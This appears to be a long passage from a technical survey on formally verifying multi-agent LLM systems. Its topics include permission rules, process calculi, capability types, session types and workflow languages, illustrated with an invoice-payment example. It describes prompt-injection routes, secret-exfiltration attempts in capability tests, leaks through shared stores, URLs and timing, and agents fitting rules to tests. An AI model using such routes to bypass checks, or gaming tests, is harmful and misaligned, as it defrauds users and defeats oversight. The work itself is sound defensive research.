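In August 2026 Google released a similar tool for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions in security rules and other configuration. The tool translates CEL into formulas for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the tool as a safeguard for rules that AI agents write or rewrite, because an agent can fit its rules to the existing tests and still get other cases wrong.

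In Google's simplest example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low or a high port number (a port number identifies a service on a computer), and writes

`request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`

where `||` means "or". The verifier checks whether the expression is true for all inputs by looking for a port that makes it false, and returns port 81. Any number from 81 to 1024 would do. A test suite that tried ports 80, 443 and 8080 would also have found the mistake, but one that tried only 80 and 8080 would not.

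In another example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production, and an agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), the production condition now applies only to port 80, and the verifier reports that the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. Developers can also state assumptions and a conclusion, such as "if the request has no approval and the user is not an administrator, the result is false". This is the same kind of query as the one for the invoice rules.

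CEL lets applications add their own functions, and the solver may not know what these do. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". Google says every reported violation is therefore real, but its announcement gives no measurements of how often the result is inconclusive. The verifier also examines nested data, such as lists of lists, only to a depth that the user sets. Cedar avoids both compromises by restricting what authors can write, but Google's tool has to handle existing CEL rules.

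### Permissions that run out

Cedar and CEL rules keep no record of past requests, so they can't enforce "pay this invoice once" unless other software counts the payments and supplies the number with each request. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds the counting to the rules. Its policies are ordered lists of permissions, each with a set number of uses. When an agent takes an action, the system counts it against the first matching permission that has uses left.

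Revising such a list can have odd effects. Suppose the first permission on the list lets a task delete object B once, and the second lets it delete object A once. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Calls | B once, then A once | A or B once, then A once |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | both succeed | the deletion of B fails |
| Delete B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
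| Delete A twice | the second fails | both succeed |

In the first row, deleting A uses up the widened permission, although the other permission would also have allowed it. This leaves no permission for deleting B. So a change that only adds permission blocks a legitimate task and also lets the agent delete A twice. Checking each request on its own would miss both effects, because at the start the task can still delete either object.

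A better rule for choosing which permission to count a use against does not solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each can be used once. When the agent deletes A, the system must use up one of them without knowing whether the agent will ask to delete B or C next, so either choice can turn out to be wrong. Barth and Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital media licences.

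Agenra therefore checks each revision for two properties. The first, client preservation, means that every sequence of calls that succeeded under the old list still succeeds under the new one if the tools return the same results. The main theorem shows that three kinds of change always have this property: raising a quota, adding permissions to the end of the list, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same action.

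The argument for quotas relies on the invariant that every permission on the new list has at least as many uses left as its counterpart on the old list. Suppose the old list charges permission 5. The new list then charges either permission 5 or an earlier match, such as permission 3. If it charges permission 5, both lists lose one use and the invariant still holds. If it charges permission 3, the old list must have skipped that permission because it was used up, so the new list is spending a use that the old list didn't have, and the invariant still holds. By induction, it holds for sequences of any length. For other revisions, a program generates a candidate relation between the old and new counters, and Lean checks that every step preserves it.

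The second property is safety, meaning that the new list admits no forbidden sequence. A list can satisfy preservation without being safe. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two sends preserves every old workflow but also permits a second send. Agenra looks for such violations by searching all sequences up to a chosen length in a model that the developer supplies. Search time grows quickly with that length. With six tools, the search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight.

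Shivakumar and colleagues tested the preservation check on 51 revisions. It approved all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. But they wrote the revisions themselves and say the set is not a representative sample of real maintenance. They also checked one change from a real application, Dyad, which had raised its free message quota from five to ten. The check approved the change, but Dyad gives back the quota when a message fails, and Agenra does not.

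Further theorems establish that, in each run, no permission exceeds its quota and a recipient's address can come only from a lookup the developer has designated. For the invoice system, such a rule could require every payment to go to the account in the supplier register. The theorems assume that calls happen one at a time, so the monitor would have to handle calls from three parallel readers one by one. They also assume that the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the verified core is correct.

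In trials with live agents, fixed attacks made an unprotected Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, the agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks, whether it had Agenra, the simpler guard or no guard. Making changes to the rules checkable is a stronger reason to use Agenra than stopping attacks.

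### Chains of allowed requests

The repaired invoice rules pass every check so far, but a fraudster's bank details can still travel from an e-mail through a reader and the coordinator to the payment agent. The rules allow each request along the way, so a query about single requests does not detect the problem.

Adding the messages to the permission rules would not help much. A rule can forbid readers to write to the coordinator, but then the system cannot process invoices. The outcome depends on what the coordinator does with a message, and the solver does not check the coordinator's code. The solver also treats the current rules as fixed, so it cannot show whether an agent could gain a new permission through a chain of grants. It keeps no record of earlier requests, so it would accept the same approved payment twice. Catching these faults requires a description of the agents themselves,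 including who can send what to whom and in what order.

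## Modelling agents as communicating processes

A process calculus is a small language for describing components that run in parallel and exchange messages. It leaves out most of what a programming language has, so that a person or a program can work out everything the components might do. *The Beauty and the Beast* (Costa, De Francisci and De Nicola, 2025), a survey of such languages in security, traces them to the 1980s. Two of the originals are still in use: Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), and Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), by Stephen Brookes, Tony Hoare and Bill Roscoe.

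### Fixed channels: CCS and CSP

Processes communicate over named channels. Each calculus has its own notation, but one set of symbols is enough here:

- c!v.P sends the value v on channel c and then continues as P.
- c?(x).P receives a value on c, calls it x, and continues as P.
- P + Q does either P or Q.
- P | Q runs P and Q in parallel.
- (ν c)P makes the channel c private to P.
- 0 does nothing.

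When one process is ready to send on a channel and another is ready to receive on it, both take a step together:

c!v.P | c?(x).Q → P | Q{v/x}

Here Q{v/x} is Q with v in place of x. The payment agent in the invoice system could look like this:

PaymentAgent = order?(d). ask!d. (ok?. pay!d. PaymentAgent + no?. PaymentAgent)

It receives the details d of an invoice, asks the approver, and pays only after "ok". A developer could easily forget the part after the plus sign, and the agent would then wait for ever after the first rejection. A reader is simpler:

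Reader = mail?(m). report!d. Reader

A language model writes the report, so d can be anything. But the channel "pay" does not occur in the reader's definition, and a CCS process can't acquire a channel that its definition lacks. So a reader can never pay directly, whatever its model does.

CSP is similar but, as Costa and colleagues explain, it lets several processes join in one event, whereas a CCS communication always has two parties. CSP also has separate operators for internal choice, which a process makes by itself, and external choice, which its surroundings can influence. Suppose a model can request a payment or a look-up in the supplier register, and the gateway is currently refusing payments. With external choice, the modelled agent requests the look-up, but a real model may keep requesting the payment. Free choice therefore has to be modelled as internal choice. A check for payments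 before approval gives the same result with either operator, but only internal choice reveals that the system can get stuck.

### Sending a channel: the π-calculus

Agents often receive access while they are running, for example when a coordinator passes a token to a helper. *A Calculus of Mobile Processes, I* (Milner, Parrow and Walker, 1992) states that CCS and CSP can express this only indirectly. The paper's π-calculus makes one change, which is to let processes send channel names as values.

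Suppose the coordinator and the bank share a private channel "pay", and the coordinator sends it to a reader over an ordinary channel c. The bank is waiting for an order on "pay", and the reader is waiting for a channel on which to send one:

(ν pay)(c!pay.C | pay?(o).B) | c?(x).x!order.R

The reader's part, after the last bar, does not contain the name "pay". One communication on c produces

(ν pay)(C | pay?(o).B | pay!order.R)

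The name "pay" has replaced x, and the private region marked by ν now includes the reader. In a second step, the reader sends its order to the bank. Parrow's *An Introduction to the π-Calculus* uses the same transition to model a server giving a client access to a printer, and describes names as access rights.

In the π-calculus this event is a single change, because a process that holds a channel's name is both connected to the channel and allowed to use it. A permission list and a connection diagram would need two changes to record it, a new right for the reader and a new line from the reader to the bank. The grant is also a step in the run, so a checker can examine what happens before and after it, whereas the solver's permission rules were fixed.

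The calculus also distinguishes handing access over from sharing it. If C, the rest of the coordinator, does not contain "pay", the coordinator has given up its access, and a law of the calculus lets us move C outside the private region. A real coordinator has given up its access only if it no longer has a copy of the token. If the token was in the language model's prompt, the model may still be able to repeat it.

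To give an agent free choice, let N be the set of names it holds and define

A(N) = Σ a!b.A(N) + Σ a?(x).A(N ∪ {x})

where the first sum covers all a and b in N, and the second covers all a in N. The agent can send any name it holds over any channel it holds, and it learns every name it receives. (It could also invent new names, but these would not give it access to the bank.) The set N grows only when a message arrives. So a reader that starts without "pay" can never use it unless some process that already holds "pay" sends it out.

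The proof fails if the payment agent is given the same freedom, with "pay" in its N, because it could then send "pay" to the coordinator, which can pass it to a reader. PaymentAgent as defined above avoids this because it only sends orders *on* "pay" and never sends "pay" itself. Milner and colleagues point out this difference between using a name as a link and passing it along. In practice, ordinary code should hold the bank token, and the language model should only be able to ask that code for a payment.

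Using ν also assumes that nobody outside the private region can guess the name. A long random token satisfies this assumption well enough, but a tool name such as `submit_payment` does not unless the gateway refuses calls from the wrong agent.

### Types for sending, receiving and location

If the free agent holds "pay", it can also receive on that channel, pose as the bank and intercept orders meant for the bank. Pierce and Sangiorgi (1993), in *Typing and subtyping for mobile processes*, prevent this with types that separate the right to send on a channel, the right to receive on it, and the right to do both. A process with both rights can pass on just one of them, but a process with only the right to send cannot pass on the right to receive. A type checker can enforce this attenuation of rights before anything runs.

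Types can also limit forwarding. A channel's type determines what the channel may carry, so a reader whose outgoing channels carry only text can't forward a channel. This guarantee fails if the real system represents a channel by a password, since a password is text.

*Resource Access Control in Systems of Mobile Agents* (Hennessy and Riely, 1998) adds locations to the process model. Agents move between locations and gain rights through messages, and a location type records which resources an agent may use at a given location. The type system guarantees that an agent uses a resource only after receiving the right to do so. For example, an invoice agent might have the right to send to a database on the company's server but no rights on a supplier's server.

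All these systems need typed code, and a language model has no type. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, concludes that software has to enforce the model's side of a conversation while it runs. Riely and Hennessy, in *Secure Resource Access for Open Systems*, had faced a similar difficulty with mobile code from strangers. They combined type checking in advance with checks at run time, and proved that security violations cannot occur at "good" sites, those under the control of one administration. For agents, the good site is the coordination code together with the gateway. Anything that comes from a model crosses its border and needs checking there. (Session types, which also fix the order of messages, extend the same idea.)

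### Ambients and capacity

Mobile ambients make location the basic notion. An ambient n[P] is a named place with a process P running inside it, and ambients can contain other ambients. Three capabilities change the nesting: "in n" moves the surrounding ambient into n, "out n" moves it out of n, and "open n" dissolves the boundary of n. A report from a reader to the coordinator then travels in an envelope:

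1. reader[ env[out reader. in coord. ⟨d⟩] ] | coord[ open env. (x).Q ]
2. reader[ ] | env[in coord. ⟨d⟩] | coord[ open env. (x).Q ]
3. reader[ ] | coord[ env[⟨d⟩] | open env. (x).Q ]
4. reader[ ] | coord[ ⟨d⟩ | (x).Q ]

In one more step Q receives d. The notation suits questions about sandboxes, since a process can leave a sandbox only with the right "out" capability. It also shows why "open" is risky. If the envelope had also contained another process, that process would now be running inside the coordinator, much as a downloaded skill does when an agent loads it. A later variant called boxed ambients drops "open" and lets processes exchange messages across a boundary instead.

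Calculi with bounded capacity give each place a limited amount of room, so that a process can enter or start only if there is space for it. For the π-calculus, König, in *Analysing Input/Output-Capabilities of Mobile Processes with a Generic Type System*, offers types that can establish upper and lower bounds on the number of active channels. Either could express "at most twelve agents at once". But an agent that finishes gives its place back, while the tokens it used are gone. If a new reader replaces each one that finishes, twelve places do not limit the batch to 4.80 dollars. (Other calculi add timing and rates, for predicting delay and load.)

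### When two processes behave the same

Process calculi come with precise definitions of "behaves the same". Costa and colleagues compare the main ones using three small systems, which we can translate into invoices:

- P = receive.check.(pay + reject)
- Q = receive.(check.pay + check.reject)
- R = receive.check.pay + receive.check.reject

All three can produce the same sequences of actions, so they are trace equivalent. But P still allows either outcome after the check, while Q fixes the outcome at the check and R fixes it on receipt. An outside observer who tries actions and sees which succeed can tell P from the other two but cannot tell Q from R, so Q and R are "testing equivalent".

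Bisimulation is stricter. A relation S between processes is a bisimulation if, for every pair (P, Q) in S and every action α,

- whenever P can do α and become P′, Q can do α and become some Q′ with (P′, Q′) in S, and
- whenever Q can do α and become Q′, P can do α and become some P′ with (P′, Q′) in S.

Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains them as a pair. P and Q above are not bisimilar. Q can receive, check and reach a state where it can only pay. The same two actions always take P to a state where it can also reject, which Q cannot match. Weak bisimulation ignores internal steps that an observer cannot see.

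Trace comparisons already appear in agent software. Sikaroudi describes a Python library in which a developer can derive a specialised agent from a general one. The library hides the steps that only the new agent has and checks that the original allows every remaining sequence. It rejects a "fast" refund agent whose extra step reaches the refunded state without an identity check, proposal or approval. The check establishes only safety, because the new agent need not offer every choice the original did.

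### Noninterference as an equivalence

The rule that an e-mail must not change the payee compares pairs of runs. A process calculus can turn such a rule into one question: do two processes behave the same? Focardi and Gorrieri (1995), in *A Classification of Security Properties for Process Algebras*, carried several definitions of secure information flow over to this setting. One of their best-known properties requires, for every process Π that uses only the channels in H,

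(ν H) E ≈ (ν H)(E | Π)

where ≈ is weak bisimilarity. Let E be the invoice system, H the e-mail channels and Π a sender. On the left no e-mail arrives, and on the right anyone may write anything. If the two are bisimilar, no sender can affect what the bank sees.

A useful invoice system fails this test, because it is supposed to pay when an invoice arrives. We have to vary only what should make no difference. For the system E, a supplier s, an amount m and any two account numbers k and k′, the requirement becomes

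(ν mail)(E | mail!(s, m, k).0) ≈ (ν mail)(E | mail!(s, m, k′).0)

If the payment agent copies the account number from the report, the bank receives k on one side and k′ on the other, and the check fails. In an alternative design, agents can send only the supplier's name and the amount to a register process, which looks up the account and is the only process connected to the bank. The two sides are then bisimilar, assuming neither k nor k′ is in the register. The proof pairs each state of the left side with the same state on the right that has k′ in place of k. Every step on one side has an identical visible step on the other.

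If the model can type any digits, even the first design wrongly passes, because both sides can pay every account. One fix is to treat account numbers as names, which an agent can repeat only after receiving them. This catches copying, but not an e-mail that asks for "the account one higher than 4711", which a language model could work out. The register design blocks such requests too, because nothing an agent types can become an account number. These requests are a good reason to prefer the stricter invariant that every payment goes to the account in the register.

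Bisimulation is harder to use than trace comparison, but it detects a sender who can block payments when trace comparison does not. Suppose one e-mail lets the payment agent continue normally, and another sometimes makes it freeze after approval. Both e-mails allow the same sequences of actions, because the run that freezes is the beginning of a run that pays, so comparing traces does not reveal the difference.

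Focardi and Gorrieri also show that parallel composition and restriction preserve some of these properties. If two components each have such a property, the combined system has it too, so a developer can check the components one at a time. In *Classification of Security Properties (Part I: Information Flow)* (2001), they applied their classification to access control case studies and automated the approach in a tool called CoSeC.

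Costa and colleagues reviewed 132 papers that apply process calculi to security, most of them about secure design. The approach has worked best on network protocols, which are short and have exact security goals. Researchers used Tamarin, a tool covered in the survey, to verify version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Other checks revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some papers model a policy monitor as a process that runs beside the system it controls, so that an action happens only if the monitor and the system perform it together. A gateway between an agent and its tools fits this model well.

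For machine learning, however, the survey doubts that process calculi are viable at all, because faults such as hallucinations emerge from the whole system. This objection applies to modelling the language model itself, which is unnecessary when the agent's decisions are represented as free choice.

### A calculus for the Model Context Protocol

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) applies the π-calculus to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools. It compares MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a research framework in which a dialogue system reads a description of each service at run time.

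In the SGD model, a service has a name, a description, required inputs, optional inputs and a flag t, which marks the service as "transactional" if it changes something. An MCP tool has a name, a description and an input schema. The translation Φ puts both the required and optional inputs into that schema. In both models, a call runs if it has every required input and returns an error otherwise. Schlapbach proves that each SGD process is bisimilar to its translation. However, the modelled MCP tool takes an extra internal step to validate its inputs, so the argument supports only weak bisimilarity.

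The reverse translation loses information because Φ turns two SGD services that differ only in the flag t into the same MCP tool, and the original service cannot be identified from the tool. The equivalence still holds because the model treats user approval as a precondition, not as an action that an observer sees. Schlapbach proposes five principles to restore the missing information.

| Principle | What a tool's description gains |
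|---|---|
| Semantic completeness | Enough meaning for an agent to interpret each input |
| Explicit action boundaries | Whether the tool reads, writes or deletes, and whether it needs approval |
| Failure mode documentation | The possible errors and how to respond to each |
| Progressive disclosure | A short summary for choosing the tool, and a full text for calling it |
| Inter-tool relationships | Which tools must run first, supply input or exclude each other |

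The claim is that MCP with these additions, MCP⁺, matches SGD exactly in both directions. Progressive disclosure saves tokens but plays no part in the equivalence, as stated in the proof. The definitions do not quite support the claim, because a tool marked "delete" becomes a transactional service and is marked "write" when translated back. This looks fixable, for instance with a richer flag.

These results are theorems about a model of MCP, not measurements of real servers. The pen-and-paper proofs cover one agent and one server whose tool descriptions never change. The gaps are also in the model, and the real standard already lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, although only as a hint.

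Several of the paper's security theorems follow from how it defines the processes. A tool that writes has the form "receive approval, then execute", so approval always comes first. This pattern is sound for the invoice system, but the theorem does not restrict who sends the approval. If the payment agent has access to the approval channel, it can approve its own payments, so the channel must be private to the approver and the tool. Another theorem states that tool descriptions cannot inject instructions if their type is inert text. That type stops software from running a description as code, but an injection only requires the language model to read the text.

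### When a calculus is worth the effort

A solver is quicker for questions about single requests. A developer can usually go straight to a model checker if the agents and channels are fixed and the question is about the order of events. A calculus is worth the considerable effort when agents hand access to one another, when the requirement compares two behaviours, or when someone wants to replace a component and show that the change can't be observed from outside. *Algebra and logic for access control* uses a calculus to analyse co-signing, roles and chains of trust, which all involve several parties acting together. Costa and colleagues name two main obstacles: the work of checking grows exponentially with the size of the model, and an inaccurate model gives false results. No algorithm can answer every such question for the full π-calculus; this is possible only for restricted fragments.

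The easiest way to get a false result is to leave a shared file or memory out of the model. Suppose the coordinator's code removes account numbers from the readers' reports, and a proof shows that no account number from an e-mail reaches the payment agent. If all five agents also keep notes in a common folder, a reader can write an account number there and the payment agent can read it. The proof is correct for the model, which omits the folder, but it doesn't hold for the real system.

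The remedy is to treat the folder as a process:

File(v) = read!v.File(v) + write?(w).File(w)

The File process offers its current content v to any reader and replaces it when someone writes. Milner and colleagues model a program variable the same way, so passing the variable to another procedure is the same step as sending "pay" to a reader. With File in the model, the route from reader to payment agent is visible, so the check fails as it should. Any noninterference check is also worth repeating, because communication through a shared store differs from direct messages. Aldini's *Classification of Security Properties in a Linda-like Process Algebra* compares the two and finds that the choice affects what the security properties can express.

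Databases, caches, logs, calendars and an agent's long-term memory can all act as such a folder, and so can the supplier register if agents may edit it. To look for stores missing from the model, a developer can have one agent write a unique string everywhere it can, then search for that string in the other agents' prompts. If the string appears in the prompt of an agent that it has no route to in the model, the model is missing a process.

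## Type systems for agent code, tools and conversations

A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if any step could receive the wrong kind of value. If the type system is sound, a program that passes will not have this kind of error on any input. Nobody can check a language model in this way, but a model acts only through code, tool calls and messages, and all three can have types.

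### Code: tracking what a program can reach

Some agents write short programs that combine several tool calls, instead of making them one by one. A type checker can examine these programs, as it does for the calculator agent of Zhou and colleagues, whose programs may produce an integer and do nothing else. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to files, networks and secrets.

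Their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), accepts programs in Scala 3, a language whose compiler can track capabilities. The agent sends TACIT a program through MCP, and the compiler checks it. TACIT runs only programs that pass, and they can reach files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library.

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as an open file. Each type has a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type may use. Suppose `f` is a file. The function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` writes a string to it and has the type

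`String ->{f} Unit`

The function takes a string, may use `f`, and returns nothing (`Unit`). A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set and is pure, so it can calculate but can't write to a file or send anything over the network. The compiler accepts a function with a smaller capture set where the program allows a larger one, but not the reverse. If the invoice company requires the readers' programs to stay within the capture set {mail, report}, a program that uses `pay` will not compile.

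Pure functions also protect secrets. TACIT returns the content of a confidential file inside a container, `Classified[String]`, which the agent cannot open. The container's `map` method applies a function to the hidden content and puts the result in a new container, but it accepts only pure functions. One program from the tests tried to use `map` to print a GitHub key:

1. `requestFileSystem("secrets")` asks for access to the directory with the secrets and creates a capability for it.
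2. `readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")` fetches the key. The result has the type `Classified[String]`, not `String`, and the program calls it `githubKey`.
3. `githubKey.map { key => … }` applies a function to the hidden key. The compiler now requires a function with an empty capture set.
4. `println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")` is the body of that function. Printing uses the input/output capability, which the program never names, so the compiler calls it `x$1` and infers the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`.

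Since {x$1} is not a subset of the empty set, the compiler reports an error at step 3, before any of the program runs, so the program never reads the key. The agent may print the container itself, but it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. To get a confidential document summarised, the agent can pass the container to a second, trusted model, which returns the summary in another container.

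Capabilities can also expire. The directory capability from step 1 is valid only inside the block of code that follows it. An agent might try to keep it by returning a function that reads a file later. That function's capture set would contain the directory capability, but the type of the block's result is not allowed to include that capability, so the compiler rejects the program. The types do not prevent a program from requesting a path outside the directory, so the library blocks such requests at run time.

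The container could also protect the invoice system. Suppose the library returns supplier e-mails as `Classified` text, and the payment function accepts only an ordinary account number. Then an agent can't copy an account number from an e-mail into a payment. The agent couldn't take the supplier's name or the amount out of the container either, so the company would need one trusted function that extracts them, looks up the account in the supplier register and submits the payment for approval. The compiler would then enforce the register design from the discussion of noninterference.

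### What TACIT has to trust

The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs approved programs, and the trusted model if there is one. That model must not keep confidential text and reuse it in later answers, and the types cannot enforce this. Odersky and colleagues treat everything else as hostile, including the cloud-hosted model that writes the programs.

Ordinary Scala programs can bypass the type system in several ways. A cast can make the compiler treat a value as a different type without checking, and reflection can find and call methods by name while a program runs. TACIT therefore compiles agent programs in "safe mode", which forbids both. Safe mode also restricts which library modules a program can use. A programmer can mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features internally, but is then responsible for making sure that it is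 safe. Machine-checked proofs exist for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further proof would be needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees.

A correct compiler can still approve a bad program if a trusted library function has the wrong type. Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, can carry information out of a computation, so TACIT contains them at run time with Scala's standard class `Try`, which turns an exception into an ordinary value. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, found in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that the earlier type of `Try` was wrong because it declared this value pure, although opening the value can throw the exception again, which uses a capability for control flow. The corrected type keeps the control-flow capabilities of the original code and drops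 the others, such as those for files. They also proved in Lean 4 that the core calculus with this feature is sound. The mistake concerned control flow, so it is not evidence that TACIT ever leaked a secret.

The guarantee does not cover some leaks. A program could reveal one bit of a secret by running longer or shorter depending on the secret's content. If TACIT allows an external command such as `git diff`, the types do not restrict what that command does.

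### How well agents work under TACIT

To test security, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. A trial counted as a leak if a secret appeared in the agent's output.

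| Model | Leaks, ordinary text | Leaks, `Classified` | Tasks done, ordinary text | Tasks done, `Classified` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 131 | 0 of 131 | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 of 131 | 0 of 131 | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The design guarantees the zeros if its assumptions hold, so the more informative result is that the agents still did their work. Sonnet's large gain may be an artifact of the set-up, since without protection it often ran out of turns or time, or stopped to warn the user about an injection. Sonnet also resisted all 120 injections without types. MiniMax, by contrast, revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user.

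TACIT was also tested with two other models on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests. It stopped all but one of the 963 attacks on o4-mini-high and all 963 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel, which the test counted as a successful attack.

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task completion rate "comparable" to that of CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks untrusted data at run time. This seems generous. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4% and 68.6%. With Gemini, however, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4%.

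Writing Scala did not otherwise seem to hinder agents. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala programs than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the customer service tests, agents had to retry at most 7.93% of programs after a compiler error, and usually fixed them in one or two attempts. The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer service domain needed a few hundred more to describe its tools.

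Pact, short for Programmatic Agent Control Types, applies types to an agent's whole plan. In this language, a plan is a program in which each tool call, model call and question to a person has a type. The model can also generate new types, workflows and policies while the plan runs, and Pact checks each one against the surrounding program as soon as the model has produced it. (A different language, also from 2026 and also called Pact, describes conversations between agents with competing interests.)

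### Tools: checking scripts and calls

An agent may also run code that neither it nor the company wrote, such as the scripts in a downloaded skill. Metere proposes three checks on a skill. Each skill comes with a manifest that declares the set D of capabilities it needs.

The first check estimates the scripts' effects by abstract interpretation, which follows a program using summaries in place of real values. A file path might be summarised as "anything in the cache folder", and a number as a range. The analyser has a rule for each operation. The rule for opening a file for writing, for example, adds the effect "write" together with the summary of the path. For a loop, the analyser repeats the rules until the summaries stop changing, and makes them coarser if they don't settle soon enough. If it finds `eval`, which runs text as code, it records "any effect" and the skill fails. The result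 is the overestimate Ê(p) from the discussion of soundness, and the script passes if Ê(p) ⊆ D.

Metere gives the example of a skill that fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares access to one website and permission to read the cache folder. The analysis shows that the script also writes to that folder, because it stores the page there first. The skill's author can declare the write or change the script. An undeclared write to a cache is harmless, but the same comparison would reveal a script that uploads files without declaring it.

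The second check covers the calls that the model makes. Each call, which Metere calls an envelope, has to pass through a single function:

dispatch : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ D} → Result

The part before the arrow is a refinement type, an ordinary type with a condition attached. Code that passes an envelope to this function compiles only if the type checker can show that the envelope's capability is in D. The model writes the envelope at run time, so the surrounding code has to test the capability before calling the function, and the type checker rejects code that omits this test.

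As defined, the condition concerns only the kind of capability. Metere calculates that an attacker can learn at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits from each call, which is 2 bits for a skill with three capabilities, but this bound counts only which capability the call uses, not the data it sends. If the skill may fetch web pages, for example, the address in one permitted request can contain a whole password.

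The third check searches all sequences of up to K calls for one that changes something without a matching approval in the log. A similar check at run time covers longer sessions.

The released software is much simpler than the design. It looks for effects with text patterns, tests envelopes at run time, and lists the possible sequences of calls one by one. Metere's soundness theorem assumes that the analyser never misses an effect, but text patterns can miss some. For example, a pattern that looks for `os.remove`, Python's command for deleting a file, would miss a script that imports the command under another name.

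The number of call sequences also grows too quickly to list them all for long sessions. With three declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of 8 calls but about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100. In the web page example, Z3 rules out violations in sessions of up to 100 calls, but the released software does not use a solver and could not list that many sequences. The evidence for the software is 53 passing unit tests and a demonstration skill. The proposal is a useful plan for a verifier, but the released version should not count as a sound one.

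### Conversations: session types and projection

A session type specifies the permitted order and content of messages in a conversation. The payment agent's type for talking to the approver might be "send the invoice details, then receive either ok or no". The approver's type swaps sending and receiving: "receive the invoice details, then send either ok or no". If both sides follow their types, each is ready for every message it receives, and neither waits for a message that never comes.

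With three or more participants, it is easier to start from one global protocol. In the invoice system, a gateway in front of the bank also takes part:

1. The payment agent sends the invoice details to the approver.
2. The approver sends "ok" or "no" to the payment agent.
3. After "ok", the payment agent sends the payment to the gateway.

Projection derives a local protocol for each participant by keeping only the steps in which it takes part.

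| Participant | Local protocol |
|---|---|
| Payment agent | Send the details; receive "ok" or "no"; after "ok", send the payment |
| Approver | Receive the details; send "ok" or "no" |
| Gateway | After "ok", receive the payment; after "no", stop |

The gateway can't follow its local protocol because the approver's answer never reaches it, so it would wait forever after a "no". Standard multiparty session types reject this protocol because they require any participant that isn't informed of a choice to behave consistently whatever the outcome. The developer would have to manually add a message informing the gateway.

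### ZipperGen

ZipperGen adds such messages automatically. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents it as a language for describing a whole workflow in one text, from which a program derives each participant's local code. The workflow consists of messages, local actions, choices and loops. A local action can be a model call, a tool call or a decision by a person. The proofs rely only on the type of an action's result, so they hold for any value of that type the model returns.

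Every choice has an owner, and in the invoice workflow `if ok@Approver` means that only the approver decides which branch to follow. When ZipperGen derives the local code, it adds control messages from the owner to the other participants in the branches, so the approver sends the decision to the gateway. Loops need control messages as well. If A tosses a coin until it shows tails and B has to take one step per toss, A must signal B each time so that B takes the right number of steps.

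Control messages also prevent a less obvious fault, caused by the order in which messages arrive. In one workflow, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the result with the reviewer's comments. If the orchestrator takes messages as they arrive, it may receive the result before the comments and be unable to continue correctly. A control message from the planner makes the orchestrator wait for the comments first.

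Bollig and colleagues proved that the local programs correctly implement the workflow and never deadlock (get stuck waiting for one another). The proofs, which they checked in Lean 4, cover every well-typed workflow, so there is no separate search for deadlocks. But an approver who never answers still holds up the batch, and a loop can run and spend money indefinitely if its owner never chooses to leave it.

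The guarantee preserves the order in the workflow, even if that order is not sensible. In the review example, the planner sends the plan to the executor without waiting for the reviewer, so the executor may finish before the reviewer has read the plan. This is deliberate, because the reviewer's comments are supposed to affect only the final answer. If the plan called for a payment, the money could be gone before the reviewer objected. To prevent this, the payment step has to depend on a message that the reviewer sends after approving.

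ZipperGen can also run workflows that a language model writes during a task. The model only has to write one valid workflow, and the proof of deadlock-freedom covers it automatically. Writing separate programs that never deadlock would be harder, since every message in one program needs a matching step in another. The model could still write a workflow that makes a payment without approval, so the coordination code should check each new workflow against the company's rules before running it.

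### Pact, the choreographic language

The other *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a global description, called a choreography. In its example, a buyer sends a title to a bookseller, the seller replies with a price, and the buyer accepts if the price is within a budget. Projection gives each party a local program in which every message has a sender and a receiver.

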